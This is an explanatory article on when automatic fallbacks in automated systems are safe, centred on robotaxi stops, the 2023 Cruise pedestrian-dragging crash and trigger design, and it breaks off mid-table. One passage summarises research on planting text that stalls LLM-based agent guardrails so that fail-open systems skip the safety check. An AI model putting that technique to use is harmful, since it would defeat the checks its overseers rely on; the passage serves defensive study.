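# When automatic fallback and recovery in AI systems is safe to run, and how to find out before deployment

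## What a fallback is and what limits its safe use

A fallback is an action that an automated system takes on its own when its checks indicate that normal operation cannot or should not continue. For example, a driverless taxi pulls over and stops when a sensor fails, and a chatbot service sends users' requests to a second language model when the first stops responding. Engineers build in fallbacks because nobody can foresee everything a deployed system will encounter, and because often nobody is available to step in fast enough. A fallback is meant to be safe, but its safety depends on conditions that designers often examine less closely than those of normal operation.

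AI systems in use today have four broad kinds of fallback. The most familiar is stopping, where the vehicle or machine ceases to move or act. A system can also call a person, as when a robotaxi (a taxi with no driver on board) reaches a construction site it cannot interpret and requests advice from a remote operator. In online services, monitoring software may replace a failing component by switching to another model or returning to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. And an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks with files, databases and other tools, may try to undo or repair its own work. Most of the public evidence and settled vocabulary concerns automated driving, and only some of it carries over to software.

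### Trigger, action, end state, return

Every fallback follows the same sequence. A trigger, which is a rule or a detector, starts the fallback and selects which one to run if the system has several. The system then takes the fallback action, such as braking, placing a call or loading an older version. The action leaves the system and its surroundings in some end state, and someone or something must then return the system to normal operation.

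*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons a privately owned automated car might have to break off its trip and start a fallback. Some are failures or sudden changes within the conditions its makers planned for, such as a dead power supply, a lost radio link or flash ice. Others arise when the car reaches the limits of those conditions. The rest are cases the designers did not think of, or dismissed as too improbable. The car has to respond to nearly all of them by stopping in the lane or on the hard shoulder, so this one simple action has to be safe in many different situations.

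The end of the sequence gets the least attention. European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its stopped position only after self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no provisions for a car whose fault persists. They also point out that a stop on the shoulder may not stay safe as the traffic around it changes. According to their summary of *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021), whether a stopped position is acceptable depends on how often vehicles end up in it, how risky it is, and how quickly someone resolves it. A position that is tolerable for two minutes may be intolerable for an hour. An assessment of a fallback therefore has to cover the time until someone resolves the end state, not just the time until the vehicle stops. The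 same applies to a rollback, which can leave an old program running on data that a newer one wrote.

### Three sets of conditions

Take a "situation" to mean everything that bears on the outcome, inside the system (speed, faults, software versions) and outside it (traffic, weather, the network connection). For any one fallback, three sets of situations matter:

- **D**: the situations in which the trigger fires.
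- **E**: the situations from which the fallback runs to its end without causing unacceptable harm. This is its operating envelope.
- **A**: the part of E that someone has shown to be safe, by argument, computation or test. This is the analysed envelope.

The fallback is hazardous in the part of D outside E, where it starts and does harm. A Cruise robotaxi was in that region in October 2023, when it pulled over in San Francisco with a pedestrian trapped beneath it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash.

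The part of D outside A is larger than the hazard, though people easily confuse the two. It contains every dangerous start, but also every unchecked start that would go well. If a fallback is unanalysed in heavy snow, we don't know whether it is dangerous there. The designer cannot tell the dangerous starts from the others without doing the analysis. A faulty analysis adds nothing to A, however convincing it looks. For example, a proof that assumes dry asphalt covers only starts on dry asphalt.

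The opposite error is a missed trigger, in which the trigger doesn't fire even though normal operation is about to cause harm and a fallback would prevent it. Engineers can make misses rarer by setting the trigger to fire more readily, but that enlarges D, and some of the added situations may lie outside E. The rule "when in doubt, stop" is therefore good only to the extent that stopping is safe in the situations that cause the doubt.

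A fallback can cause harm even when it was right to trigger it. Kröger and Brettin describe a stranded car that faces unacceptable risk whether it stays put or moves off. The mistake in such a case was made earlier, when the car was allowed to drive where its only fallback would be unsafe.

### A worked example with two cars

An automated car drives along a straight city street at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h). A car with a human driver follows 13.9 metres behind at the same speed, a gap of one second. Something fails in the automated car, and its fallback brakes it to a stop in the lane. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s².

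A car that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. The following car also covers vτ during its driver's reaction time τ. With an initial gap g, the two cars stay apart if

g + v²/(2·a_front) > v·τ + v²/(2·a_rear)

The formula compares only the final positions, which is enough here because the rear car remains faster until it stops. The right-hand side is 20.85 + 16.1, or about 37 metres. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 24.2 metres before stopping, the left-hand side is 38.1 metres, and the cars end up about 1.1 metres apart. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 16.1 metres and the follower hits it some 2.3 seconds after the braking began, with a speed difference of about 9 m/s. The follower can avoid a collision only if the automated car's deceleration stays below roughly 4.2 m/s².

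| Automated car brakes at | Gap at the start | Follower reacts after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 13.9 m | 1.5 s | 1.1 m remain |
| 6 m/s² | 13.9 m | 1.5 s | collision at about 9 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 27.8 m | 1.5 s | 7 m remain |
| 4 m/s² | 13.9 m | 2.0 s | collision at about 6 m/s |

In all four rows, the fallback works as designed and the car brakes to a stop. Whether the situation is inside the envelope depends on one number in the software, the distance another person keeps, and how quickly that person reacts. The car can measure the distance, but it cannot know the reaction time in advance. In the first row, a reaction slower by less than a tenth of a second would use up the 1.1 metres of margin.

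Braking more softly protects the driver behind but increases the risk to anyone in front, because the stop needs eight more metres of clear road. Each braking setting has its own envelope, and neither envelope contains the other. Engineers can compute such envelopes in advance for machines whose motion is well understood, and the inequality above is close to the simplest example.

If anything, the example understates the risk to the following driver. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, cite a reaction time of 2 seconds for the great majority of drivers and a road-design value of 2.5 seconds, and they put realistic human deceleration at 3.41 m/s². They studied remotely driven cars that brake to a halt when the radio link fails. From drone recordings of a straight urban road, they took about 186,000 moments at which one vehicle was following another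 and simulated a lost connection in the front vehicle for each. With a follower who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes steadily, 27.44 per cent of the moments ended in a collision when the front vehicle also braked at 3.41 m/s², and 6.24 per cent did when it braked at half that rate. A more elaborate driver model gave 46.65 per cent for the harder braking and 7.19 per cent for the gentler.

The researchers stress that these shares are not crash rates. Successive video frames of the same pair of cars are nearly duplicates, and the study does not account for how often links fail or how often cars follow that closely. It does show that ordinary city traffic produces many situations in which a plain hard stop would be unsafe. The "blind spot" in the title is the traffic behind the car, which published safety analyses of remote driving had hardly covered.

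### Why a good record in normal operation says little

The chance that a fallback causes harm in a given hour of operation is a product:

P(harm by the fallback) = P(trigger fires) × P(harm, given that the trigger has fired)

Millions of uneventful hours can show that the first factor is small, but they provide almost no information about the second because the fallback was not running. The braking simulation by Brettin and colleagues is an attempt to estimate the second factor for one fallback on one street.

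Suppose a fleet has driven for a million hours without injuring anyone, and its emergency stop has run 200 times. Only those 200 activations are evidence about whether the stop is safe. When n independent trials produce no harm, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3/n. Here that is 1.5 per cent of activations, which is weak assurance for a last line of defence. The calculation also assumes that the 200 activations are representative of future ones. They probably are not, because most will have had common, mild causes, and dangerous combinations of causes are rare.

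Practising the manoeuvre on a clear road with a healthy car has a similar weakness, because it samples situations outside D. A fallback runs when something is already wrong, and the same problem may make the fallback harder to carry out. For example, a downpour that obscures the cameras' view can also hide the kerb the car is meant to pull up to.

### The operational design domain is something else

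In automated driving, the conditions of use are called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the ODD in its standard J3016 as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function", including limits of place, weather and time of day. An ODD is the designers' statement about normal operation, whereas an operating envelope is a fact about one particular fallback, whether or not anyone has written it down.

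A car can be inside its ODD when a fallback is outside its envelope, or the other way round. The street in the example may be well inside the ODD, dry and in daylight, but the hard stop is outside its envelope because of the car behind. If snow begins to fall on an empty road, the car may leave its ODD and still stop at the kerb without harming anyone.

Under J3016, a fallback is due when the system seriously fails or the vehicle leaves its ODD. In the second case, the fallback has to work at or beyond the limits of what the designers planned for. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD, where a remote operator takes over to drive it through. If the connection drops halfway, only the automated driving system is left to stop the car safely, and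 it needed help because nobody had designed it for this site. The paper proposes allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still bring itself to an adequate stop without a connection. In the terms used above, this would limit operation so that D stays within E. Remote operators could then no longer help in every place the automation cannot handle.

The envelope E bounds the fallback, whereas the "operational envelope" in shipping bounds the whole system. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) describes the operational envelope as the conditions under which a system is designed to operate safely. In the maritime standard it cites, these include operation under human control. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), which follows the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, says that leaving the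 operational envelope should trigger a fallback.

### A minimal risk condition may not be a safe state

J3016 also supplies the usual term for the end state of an automated vehicle's fallback, the "minimal risk condition". Brettin and colleagues quote the standard as defining this as a "stable, stopped condition" that a user or the driving system may bring about to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driving that brings the vehicle to this condition is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. The definition does not require the remaining risk to be low, and Koopman notes that it need not even be the minimum in any objective sense.

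A safe state is a stronger notion than a minimal risk condition. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one "in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". This presupposes a threshold above which people no longer accept the risk. The threshold stays the same when the available options get worse, so a minimal risk condition, which is the least risky option left, can lie above it. For example, stopping in the traffic lane of a motorway may be the least bad option open to a crippled car and still be unacceptable. Stolte and colleagues report that, among older documents, a draft of the standard ISO 21448 equated the two terms, whereas the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept them apart.

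The kinds of harm a definition covers also matter. J3016 refers to the risk of a crash, while BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, refers to "a collision or other loss". *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists an automated vehicle in Austin that reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. The vehicle hit nobody, so a definition limited to crashes would not count the obstruction as harm.

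Regulators seem to be moving away from the word "minimal", at least in places. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules, lists a late amendment that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex table. A second entry on the site lists the drafters' changes as going into the final text. "Mitigated" is the more accurate word because it means only that the risk has been reduced.

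### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and common cause

Engineers like to call a system fail-safe. Stolte and colleagues found the word in wide use with conflicting meanings or none, and they tie it to a specific combination of faults, f. For that combination, a system is

- fail-operational if it still does its job at full performance and remains in a safe state;
- fail-degraded if it does its job below full performance and remains in a safe state, like a car engine in "limp home" mode, which finishes the trip slowly;
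- fail-safe if it gives up its job and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state;
- fail-unsafe if it cannot maintain a safe state.

A robotaxi that stops is meant to be fail-safe, and a service that switches to a weaker model is meant to be fail-degraded. Neither term is justified until someone has shown that the resulting state is safe.

The label also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors, one of which switches itself off when it develops a fault. That motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor can supply all the force the car needs, and fail-degraded if it supplies less but still enough to drive safely. If it supplies too little for that, the steering is unsafe even though the first motor shut down as intended. They add that a single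 uncovered combination of faults invalidates a claim about the entire system. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which treats a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation.

Car makers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, because the number of possible fault combinations grows very fast. This assumption fails when faults have a common cause, meaning one event that disables both normal operation and something the fallback needs. A power failure can disable both the driving computer and the brake controller meant to stop the car. A data centre outage takes down both the main model and a standby hosted there. An agent that deleted the wrong files because it misidentified a folder may restore the wrong files for the same reason.

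Duplicate parts help little against this. Kröger and Brettin point to nuclear power, where experience has shown that adding more of the same component does not by itself make vital safety systems extremely reliable. The remedy there is diversity, such as emergency diesel generators of different designs, so that one flaw cannot disable them all. The small number obtained by multiplying the main system's failure probability by the backup's is valid only if the two failures are independent. With a common cause, the same event puts the situation into D and takes it out of E.

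## When the trigger misreads the situation

The event that makes a fallback necessary can also cause the trigger that should start it to give the wrong result. A trigger relies on measurements such as camera images, wheel speeds, error codes or response times. Software uses these to estimate what is happening, for example whether a collision has occurred or a model has stopped responding. A rule fires the trigger when the estimate crosses a threshold, and if the system has several fallbacks, another rule selects one. An error at any of these steps can start the wrong action or prevent any action from starting, even if every component works to its specification.

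### Silent, needless, late and wrong

A trigger can fail to fire when it should. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a case in San Francisco on 8 May 2025, when a person on an electric scooter ran into one of the company's empty robotaxis and fell beside it. The car then began to move, but it stopped without touching the rider, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. Zoox found that when a car was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, its software could lose track of a person lying at certain spots next to it, and the car could drive off. The company recalled the software on 270 vehicles. The new version tracks nearby pedestrians better and keeps the car from moving when someone is close.

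The same company's cars also had a trigger that fired without need. *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles* (Varghese, 2025) describes two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists after Zoox cars braked unexpectedly. The software braked when cyclists or motorcyclists were near or approaching fast, so the cars were likely to stop suddenly when doing so endangered those riders.

A late trigger detects the danger correctly but leaves the fallback too little time to work. Software that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms, but it also triggers later, which leaves a vehicle less road to stop in.

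The remaining error is to pick the wrong fallback. The trigger fires at the right moment, but the software has misclassified the emergency. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because it only affects whether the software acts. The Cruise crash of October 2023 was mainly an error of this kind.

### Monitors that share the inputs of what they monitor

Driving software keeps a world model, a running list of the objects around the car with their positions and speeds, which the planner uses to steer. If a safety monitor reads the same list, it doesn't have to interpret the sensor data again, but it will miss the same objects as the planner when the list leaves them out.

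Suppose the tracking software loses a pedestrian in one encounter out of 10,000, and a monitor meant to catch dangerous situations misses one in 100 in tests. If the two failures were independent, both would occur in one encounter out of a million. But if the monitor relies on the tracker's list, it misses nearly every pedestrian who has dropped off that list, and both failures occur in about one encounter out of 10,000. The test result of one miss in 100 was accurate, but it came from encounters in which the list was right. The joint failure rate depends on how often the monitor misses when the tracker has already failed, and ordinary testing produces few such cases.

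### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Most public knowledge of the crash comes from two documents that the robotaxi company Cruise commissioned and filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). One is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mainly about the company's dealings with officials. The other is a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman merged their timelines into one. He advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

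At about 9:29 p.m., a woman started across 5th Street at Market Street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the lane of an empty Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, in front of a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car struck her.

| Time | Event |
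|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.3 s | The Cruise software classifies her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and records a side collision |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
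| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car into a fault state |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop |

Between 1.83 and 8.8 seconds, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). When it made its final stop, she was mostly under its rear, with a tyre on at least one of her legs.

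The car moved off again because of how its software classified collisions. According to Exponent, a collision detector combined several streams of data and registered an impact when they passed a threshold. It then ranked the severity of the impact, based partly on the type of object and which side of the car it had touched, and this ranking determined the response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over out of traffic after many collisions, but after others it would stop and stay where it was.

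Losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect the response, because the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person. But the software got the woman's position wrong. The detector used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidars, the laser scanners used for tracking, which detected only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The track therefore put the object at the side, and the detector recorded a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision, but the prescribed response to a side collision with this severity ranking was to stop in the outermost lane.

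The car was already in the outermost lane and might have stayed where it was if not for another error. The map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a permitted stopping place. Exponent names the side-collision finding as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Koopman takes this as a reminder that a system can be dangerous because of what it cannot do, even when nothing in it is broken.

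### What the pullover took for granted

Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught on it, the car needs to move to reach a better place, and it can roll freely. None of these conditions held, and the car had data indicating that each was false.

The clearest contradiction was between two of the software's own outputs. A quarter of a second before the impact, the software began to brake and steer because it had detected occupied space directly in front of the car. Moments later, the collision detector placed the impact at the side. A check comparing the reason for braking with the recorded location of the impact would have found the mismatch.

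The car had also tracked the woman for some 38 seconds and still recognised her 0.3 seconds before hitting her. Koopman writes that its behaviour was consistent with "forgetting" a pedestrian, although someone who has just been struck a few feet away is almost certainly still nearby. The anti-lock brakes intervened as the front wheel went over her. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the left side from the impact to the final stop, and the software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. A row of flexible posts separated the car's lane from the bicycle lane on the right. The car's sensors could presumably detect these posts, which were evidence that there was no other traffic lane beyond them.

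Another misreading ended the dragging. The woman's legs made one rear wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and the monitoring software treated the accumulated difference as a malfunction. Cruise graded such malfunctions from defects that could wait until the end of the shift to a total loss of the driving system, and this one required a stop. Stopping was the right response, though nothing in the car had recognised a person. Quinn Emanuel reports that if the software had not registered a fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block while searching for a place to pull over.

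This last trigger was also late. It fired four seconds after the dragging began, and the car took three more seconds to stop. Exponent says that the fault state initiated an "immediate stop". Koopman disputes that description because Cruise's own list describes a gradual slowing for the state he believes applied. The timing supports him, since even from the top speed of 7.7 mph, stopping over three seconds requires an average deceleration of at most 1.2 m/s², about a quarter of the deceleration in the car's first stop.

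The software allowed only a twentieth of a second between stopping and driving on, so no person had a chance to intervene. Remote staff in Arizona had pictures and sound from the car within about five seconds of the impact, and one of them later recalled that it "was already pulling over to the side". According to a message from Cruise's chief operating officer, transcribed in Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, staff connected even later, after the car had moved one to two lengths.

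That interval also means that the car's own software must have made the "minor collision" classification that set the car moving, whatever the remote staff may have called the crash afterwards. Quinn Emanuel attributes the "minor collision" explanation to the remote staff, but the meeting notes that Luu transcribes record only that the crash was "detected as a minor collision" and that a pullover was therefore the designed response.

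### The recall

On 2 November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems (US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recall 23E-086). Cruise said that after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path, the software could make the car pull over when it should have remained stationary. The company updated the software and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary after the 2 October collision. The recall report does not explain how the new version decides whether to pull over or stay put, so an outsider can't judge whether the update fixed the general weakness or only this instance of it.

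After three weeks of simulations and a search through past driving data, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is very rare for a single car, but a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would have one to ten of them annually. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles in total, for which the estimate implies 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions. It was therefore unlucky to have one so early, though not extremely unlucky if the higher rate is correct.

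NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that closed the agency's investigation, shows how few examples there were of what the software did after hitting a pedestrian. Of the 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified as relevant, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and five of those ended in a collision, so the reports contained at most five such examples to learn from. Cruise had stopped operating by the time the agency closed the investigation in January 2025.

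### Was it foreseeable?

People at Cruise thought the sequence of events was almost impossible to anticipate. The morning after the crash, the company's deputy general counsel wrote in talking points for NHTSA, transcribed by Luu, that it "would not be reasonable to expect" another car to hit the pedestrian and send her into the robotaxi's lane. After a meeting with California's motor vehicle department, she agreed with a colleague that the regulators' question was an "insane hypothetical". When engineers asked whether the fleet should stop driving until a quick fix could help the cars detect people beneath them, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the accident an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided against stopping the fleet.

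Koopman answers that such judgements do not change the fact that the crash happened, and that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. Other road users will do foolish and illegal things around a robotaxi, and it has to respond sensibly to nearly all of them. He also thinks there were warnings before the crash. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for what such a collision might lead to.

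Cruise wrote in a public statement that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman, and it has a fair case about the first impact. By Exponent's calculation, a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in the lane, would just have prevented contact, and a human driver would probably not have reacted in time. The car sent its command half a second after she landed. Braking sooner might have made the impact less severe.

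But the remarks about hypotheticals concerned the first impact, and the argument is much weaker for the pullover. A designer doesn't need to foresee a hit-and-run in the next lane to see that a car should not drive off with someone underneath it. A cyclist could fall or a pedestrian could trip in front of the car, with the same result. The designers had provided for the car to stay put after a frontal collision. Somebody at the meeting with NHTSA remarked that moving is the last thing one would want to do with a pedestrian under the vehicle, and the participants disagree only on who said it. The danger was understood, but nobody seems to have asked how the software would behave if it got the location of the impact wrong, which is a standard question in the hazard analyses described later. Exponent makes the same distinction between the impact and the pullover, finding that an attentive driver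 probably could not have avoided hitting her but would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

### When outsiders set off the trigger

Anyone who learns what triggers a fallback can trigger it on purpose. In July 2023 an activist group in San Francisco, Safe Street Rebel, protested against robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Cruise and Waymo cars. Each car stood still until someone removed the cone. Security researchers have shown in experiments that they can make driving software detect obstacles that do not exist, and that the software may brake for them.

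The usual way of calculating risk fails when someone triggers the fallback deliberately, because an attacker can wait for a bad moment. Accidental false alarms happen at all sorts of moments, most of them harmless, so an engineer can multiply how often they happen by how often they do damage. In the braking simulation by Brettin and colleagues in the previous section, even the gentler stop ended in a collision in about 6 per cent of the recorded moments with the simpler driver model. That is the probability of a collision if the stop is triggered at random, but an attacker standing at the kerb could choose one of those moments.

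Software services have the same weakness. Many AI agents have a guardrail, a safety filter that checks what the agent reads or is about to do, and this filter is often a language model. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that text planted in material an agent fetches can keep such a filter reasoning far longer than it should. In tests of the filter alone, it used 13 to 63 times as many tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes. In complete systems, the delay grew by up to 148 times. The attacker needed no access to the agent or its instructions, and text developed against one freely available model also worked on eight others. Where several agents shared a filter, one document containing such text could delay all of them.

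When the filter's check takes too long, the system around it can either fail closed or fail open, depending on the designer's choice. A system that fails closed blocks the agent until the check is complete, which lets an attacker shut down the service by delaying the check. If the system fails open, the agent continues unchecked and the same delay bypasses the safeguard. *From Shield to Target* found that delay became a way past the safety check when filters failed open under resource limits. Failing closed is the better choice for an agent that can do serious damage. For one that only sorts newsletters, an occasional unchecked step may matter less than an assistant that any web page can freeze.

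### The price of sensitivity

A more sensitive trigger is easier to abuse, because an attacker needs less to reach the threshold. Even without an attacker, it can raise many more false alarms for each extra emergency it catches. Suppose a fleet has a real emergency once in 10,000 hours of driving. Its trigger catches 99 per cent of them and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, so roughly ten of every eleven stops are needless. If the engineers lower the threshold so that the trigger catches 99.9 per cent, false alarms rise to one in 100 hours. The change catches one additional emergency in about 1.1 million hours and adds some 10,000 needless stops over the same period.

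The lower threshold is worthwhile if fewer than one in 10,000 needless stops leads to an injury as bad as the one prevented. That would be risky to assume in dense traffic. Attackers who trigger stops deliberately weaken the case further, because their stops add to the accidental ones and come at worse moments.

Safety filters have a version of this problem, in which the sensitivity comes from the thoroughness of the check. *From Shield to Target* argues that the attack it describes exploits the same faithful instruction-following that makes structured safety reasoning possible. It also reports that existing countermeasures were of limited help.

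### Defences and what they cost

The usual advice is to have a second, independent detector confirm the alarm. The benefit depends on the rule for combining their outputs. Assume that each detector misses 2 per cent of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary situations, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for acting | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
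| One detector alone | 2% | 1% |
| Either of two fires | 0.04% | 1.99% |
| Both must fire | 3.96% | 0.01% |

Requiring both to fire nearly eliminates false alarms and forces an attacker to fool two sensors at once, but it almost doubles the misses. Acting when either one fires has the opposite effect. The rule can differ by action. After a collision, a signal from one detector that a person may be under the car can be enough to keep it still, while driving off requires every detector to show that the space is clear. Koopman recommends something close to this when he writes that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the vehicle, should be unambiguous before the vehicle moves. This approach needs extra hardware and leaves more cars standing in the road because one sensor is dirty.

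The figures in the table apply only to detectors that do not share a world model. Zoox says its cars have a "separate, parallel system" that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. It cited this as one of two reasons the fault in its recall did not create the same risk at higher speeds. A detector that senses the impact directly can work without having detected the person beforehand.

Confirmation also doesn't help when someone puts a cone on the car's bonnet, because the cone is real and every working sensor will confirm it. It helps when the first sensor detects an obstacle that isn't there, since a second sensor of a different kind can contradict it. The operator's best response to interference like the cone is probably to get the car moving again quickly.

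A pause before any movement that can't be undone would have been the simplest protection in the Cruise crash. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after every collision. Cruise's remote staff were connected within about five seconds, so a ten-second wait might have been enough for someone to take in what the cameras showed. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis had encouraged a design that clears the road as fast as possible. Pausing keeps the car in traffic for longer, with the dangers that the next section describes, and every minor bump takes up a remote worker's attention. The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers, because driving off when the time runs out would only delay the danger.

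Rate limits restrict how often a trigger may fire or how many resources it may use. An operator can cap the number of cars that carry out the same fallback on one street, or the computing time that a safety filter spends on a single document. *From Shield to Target* calls for designs that limit resource use in this way. A cap per document also prevents one poisoned page from tying up the filter for every agent that shares it. However, a limit applies whether a surge comes from an attack or a real emergency. In an earthquake or a widespread network failure, dozens of cars may have good reason to stop within the same minute, and any car over the cap needs another safe fallback.

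## Stopping as a fallback

A car that cannot continue its trip has to stop. How much harm this causes depends on how the car brakes, where it stops and how long it stays there. The table lists designers' four basic options, each of which needs more working equipment than the one above it.

| Fallback | What must still work | Where the car ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in lane | Brakes | In a traffic lane, perhaps at an angle |
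| Brake gently in lane | Brakes, steering, knowledge of the lane and of the road ahead | In a traffic lane |
| Pull over | All of that, plus a view to the side and behind, a map or a detected road edge, and free space | At the kerb or on the hard shoulder |
| Drive on to a safer place | Nearly the whole driving system, plus a reliable self-diagnosis | In a car park, a depot or a quiet street |

### What each stop requires

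A car can still make a hard stop when almost everything else has failed, because it doesn't need to see the road and can do without steering if it stops quickly enough. Suppose a car enters a bend with a radius of 200 metres at 50 km/h, and its steering fails with the wheels pointing straight ahead. Before it stops, it will stray from its path by about d²/2R, where d is the stopping distance and R is the radius of the bend. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 16 metres and strays 0.65 metres, which may just keep it in its lane. At 1.71 m/s², it takes 56 metres to stop and strays about 8 metres, into the oncoming lane or onto the pavement.

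A gentle stop therefore needs working steering and a clear road ahead. For remotely driven cars, researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor", which Brettin and colleagues discuss in their braking simulation paper. The remote driver sees the path the car would follow if the connection broke, and must always keep that path clear. If the corridor is long, the driver may have to crawl through traffic to keep it clear. If it is short, the car has to brake almost fully to stay inside it, and could again be hit from behind. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van can also step into a corridor that looked empty.

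To pull over, the car also has to find a suitable place and cross any lanes in between. Stopping in a bad place can undo the benefit. Tandon and colleagues list a 2024 case in Austin in which several robotaxis pulled over during severe weather, as designed, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. ISO 23793, the international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, treats pulling over separately. Its first part covers stops straight ahead and stops within the lane. According to Kröger and Brettin, a second part, which is still a draft, covers stops on the hard shoulder.

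A car can keep driving after a fault that limits what it can do but doesn't disable it. For example, a car whose sensors have lost some of their range might still drive slowly on simple roads. Kröger and Brettin mention a harder case, a car that has lost the redundancy in its power supply. It drives as well as before, but one more failure could leave it with no power. They found that the rules do not specify what a car in this condition should do.

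### Why the safest place takes the most equipment

A safe stopping place is usually some distance away, and the car has to find it, check that it is free and steer to it. The car also has to keep working for longer, which leaves more time for a second fault to occur. A hard stop from 50 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 2.3 seconds, and a gentle one at 1.71 m/s² takes about 8. A five-minute drive to a car park takes 130 times as long as the hard stop.

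The faults that trigger a fallback also disable the equipment needed for better options. A car that has lost its cameras can't look for a gap at the kerb, and one that has lost its main computer may have only a brake controller left. The most severe failures therefore tend to leave the car in the most dangerous places. Designers can reduce this problem by giving the stopping function its own sensors and power supply, which adds to the cost of the car.

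A remotely driven car loses its driver when its radio link fails, but a self-driving car still has its sensors, brakes and steering. If a self-driving car stops dead in its lane when the link fails, either its designers chose that response or its software depends on the link for something else.

According to Kröger and Brettin's summary, Gyllenhammar and colleagues call for a hierarchy of stops, so that a car uses the best one it can still carry out. This is a sensible default, but the ranking assumes that moving the car does no harm. In the Cruise crash, the car should have stayed put, which is the crudest option.

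How responders can move a stopped car also depends on its design. In the Austin shooting case, emergency workers steered the car out of the way by hand. They could not do that with a Zoox robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals (Fortune, 2024).

### Harm from the braking itself

Many designers of remotely driven cars rely on an immediate stop in the lane if the connection fails. Brettin and colleagues tested this plan in the braking simulation described earlier. From the recordings, they kept only pairs in which one vehicle was clearly following the other. The two had to be pointing within 15 degrees of the same direction, no more than a metre out of line, and together for at least a second, with no pedestrian or cyclist between them.

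The simple driver model brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s² after the reaction time. The more elaborate "intelligent driver model", which comes from research on traffic flow, continually adjusts its braking to the speed and the gap. The researchers added the same reaction delay to it. The table gives the percentage of starting moments that ended in a collision.

| Reaction time | Front brakes at 3.41 m/s², simple model | Same, intelligent driver model | Front brakes at 1.71 m/s², simple model | Same, intelligent driver model |
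|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
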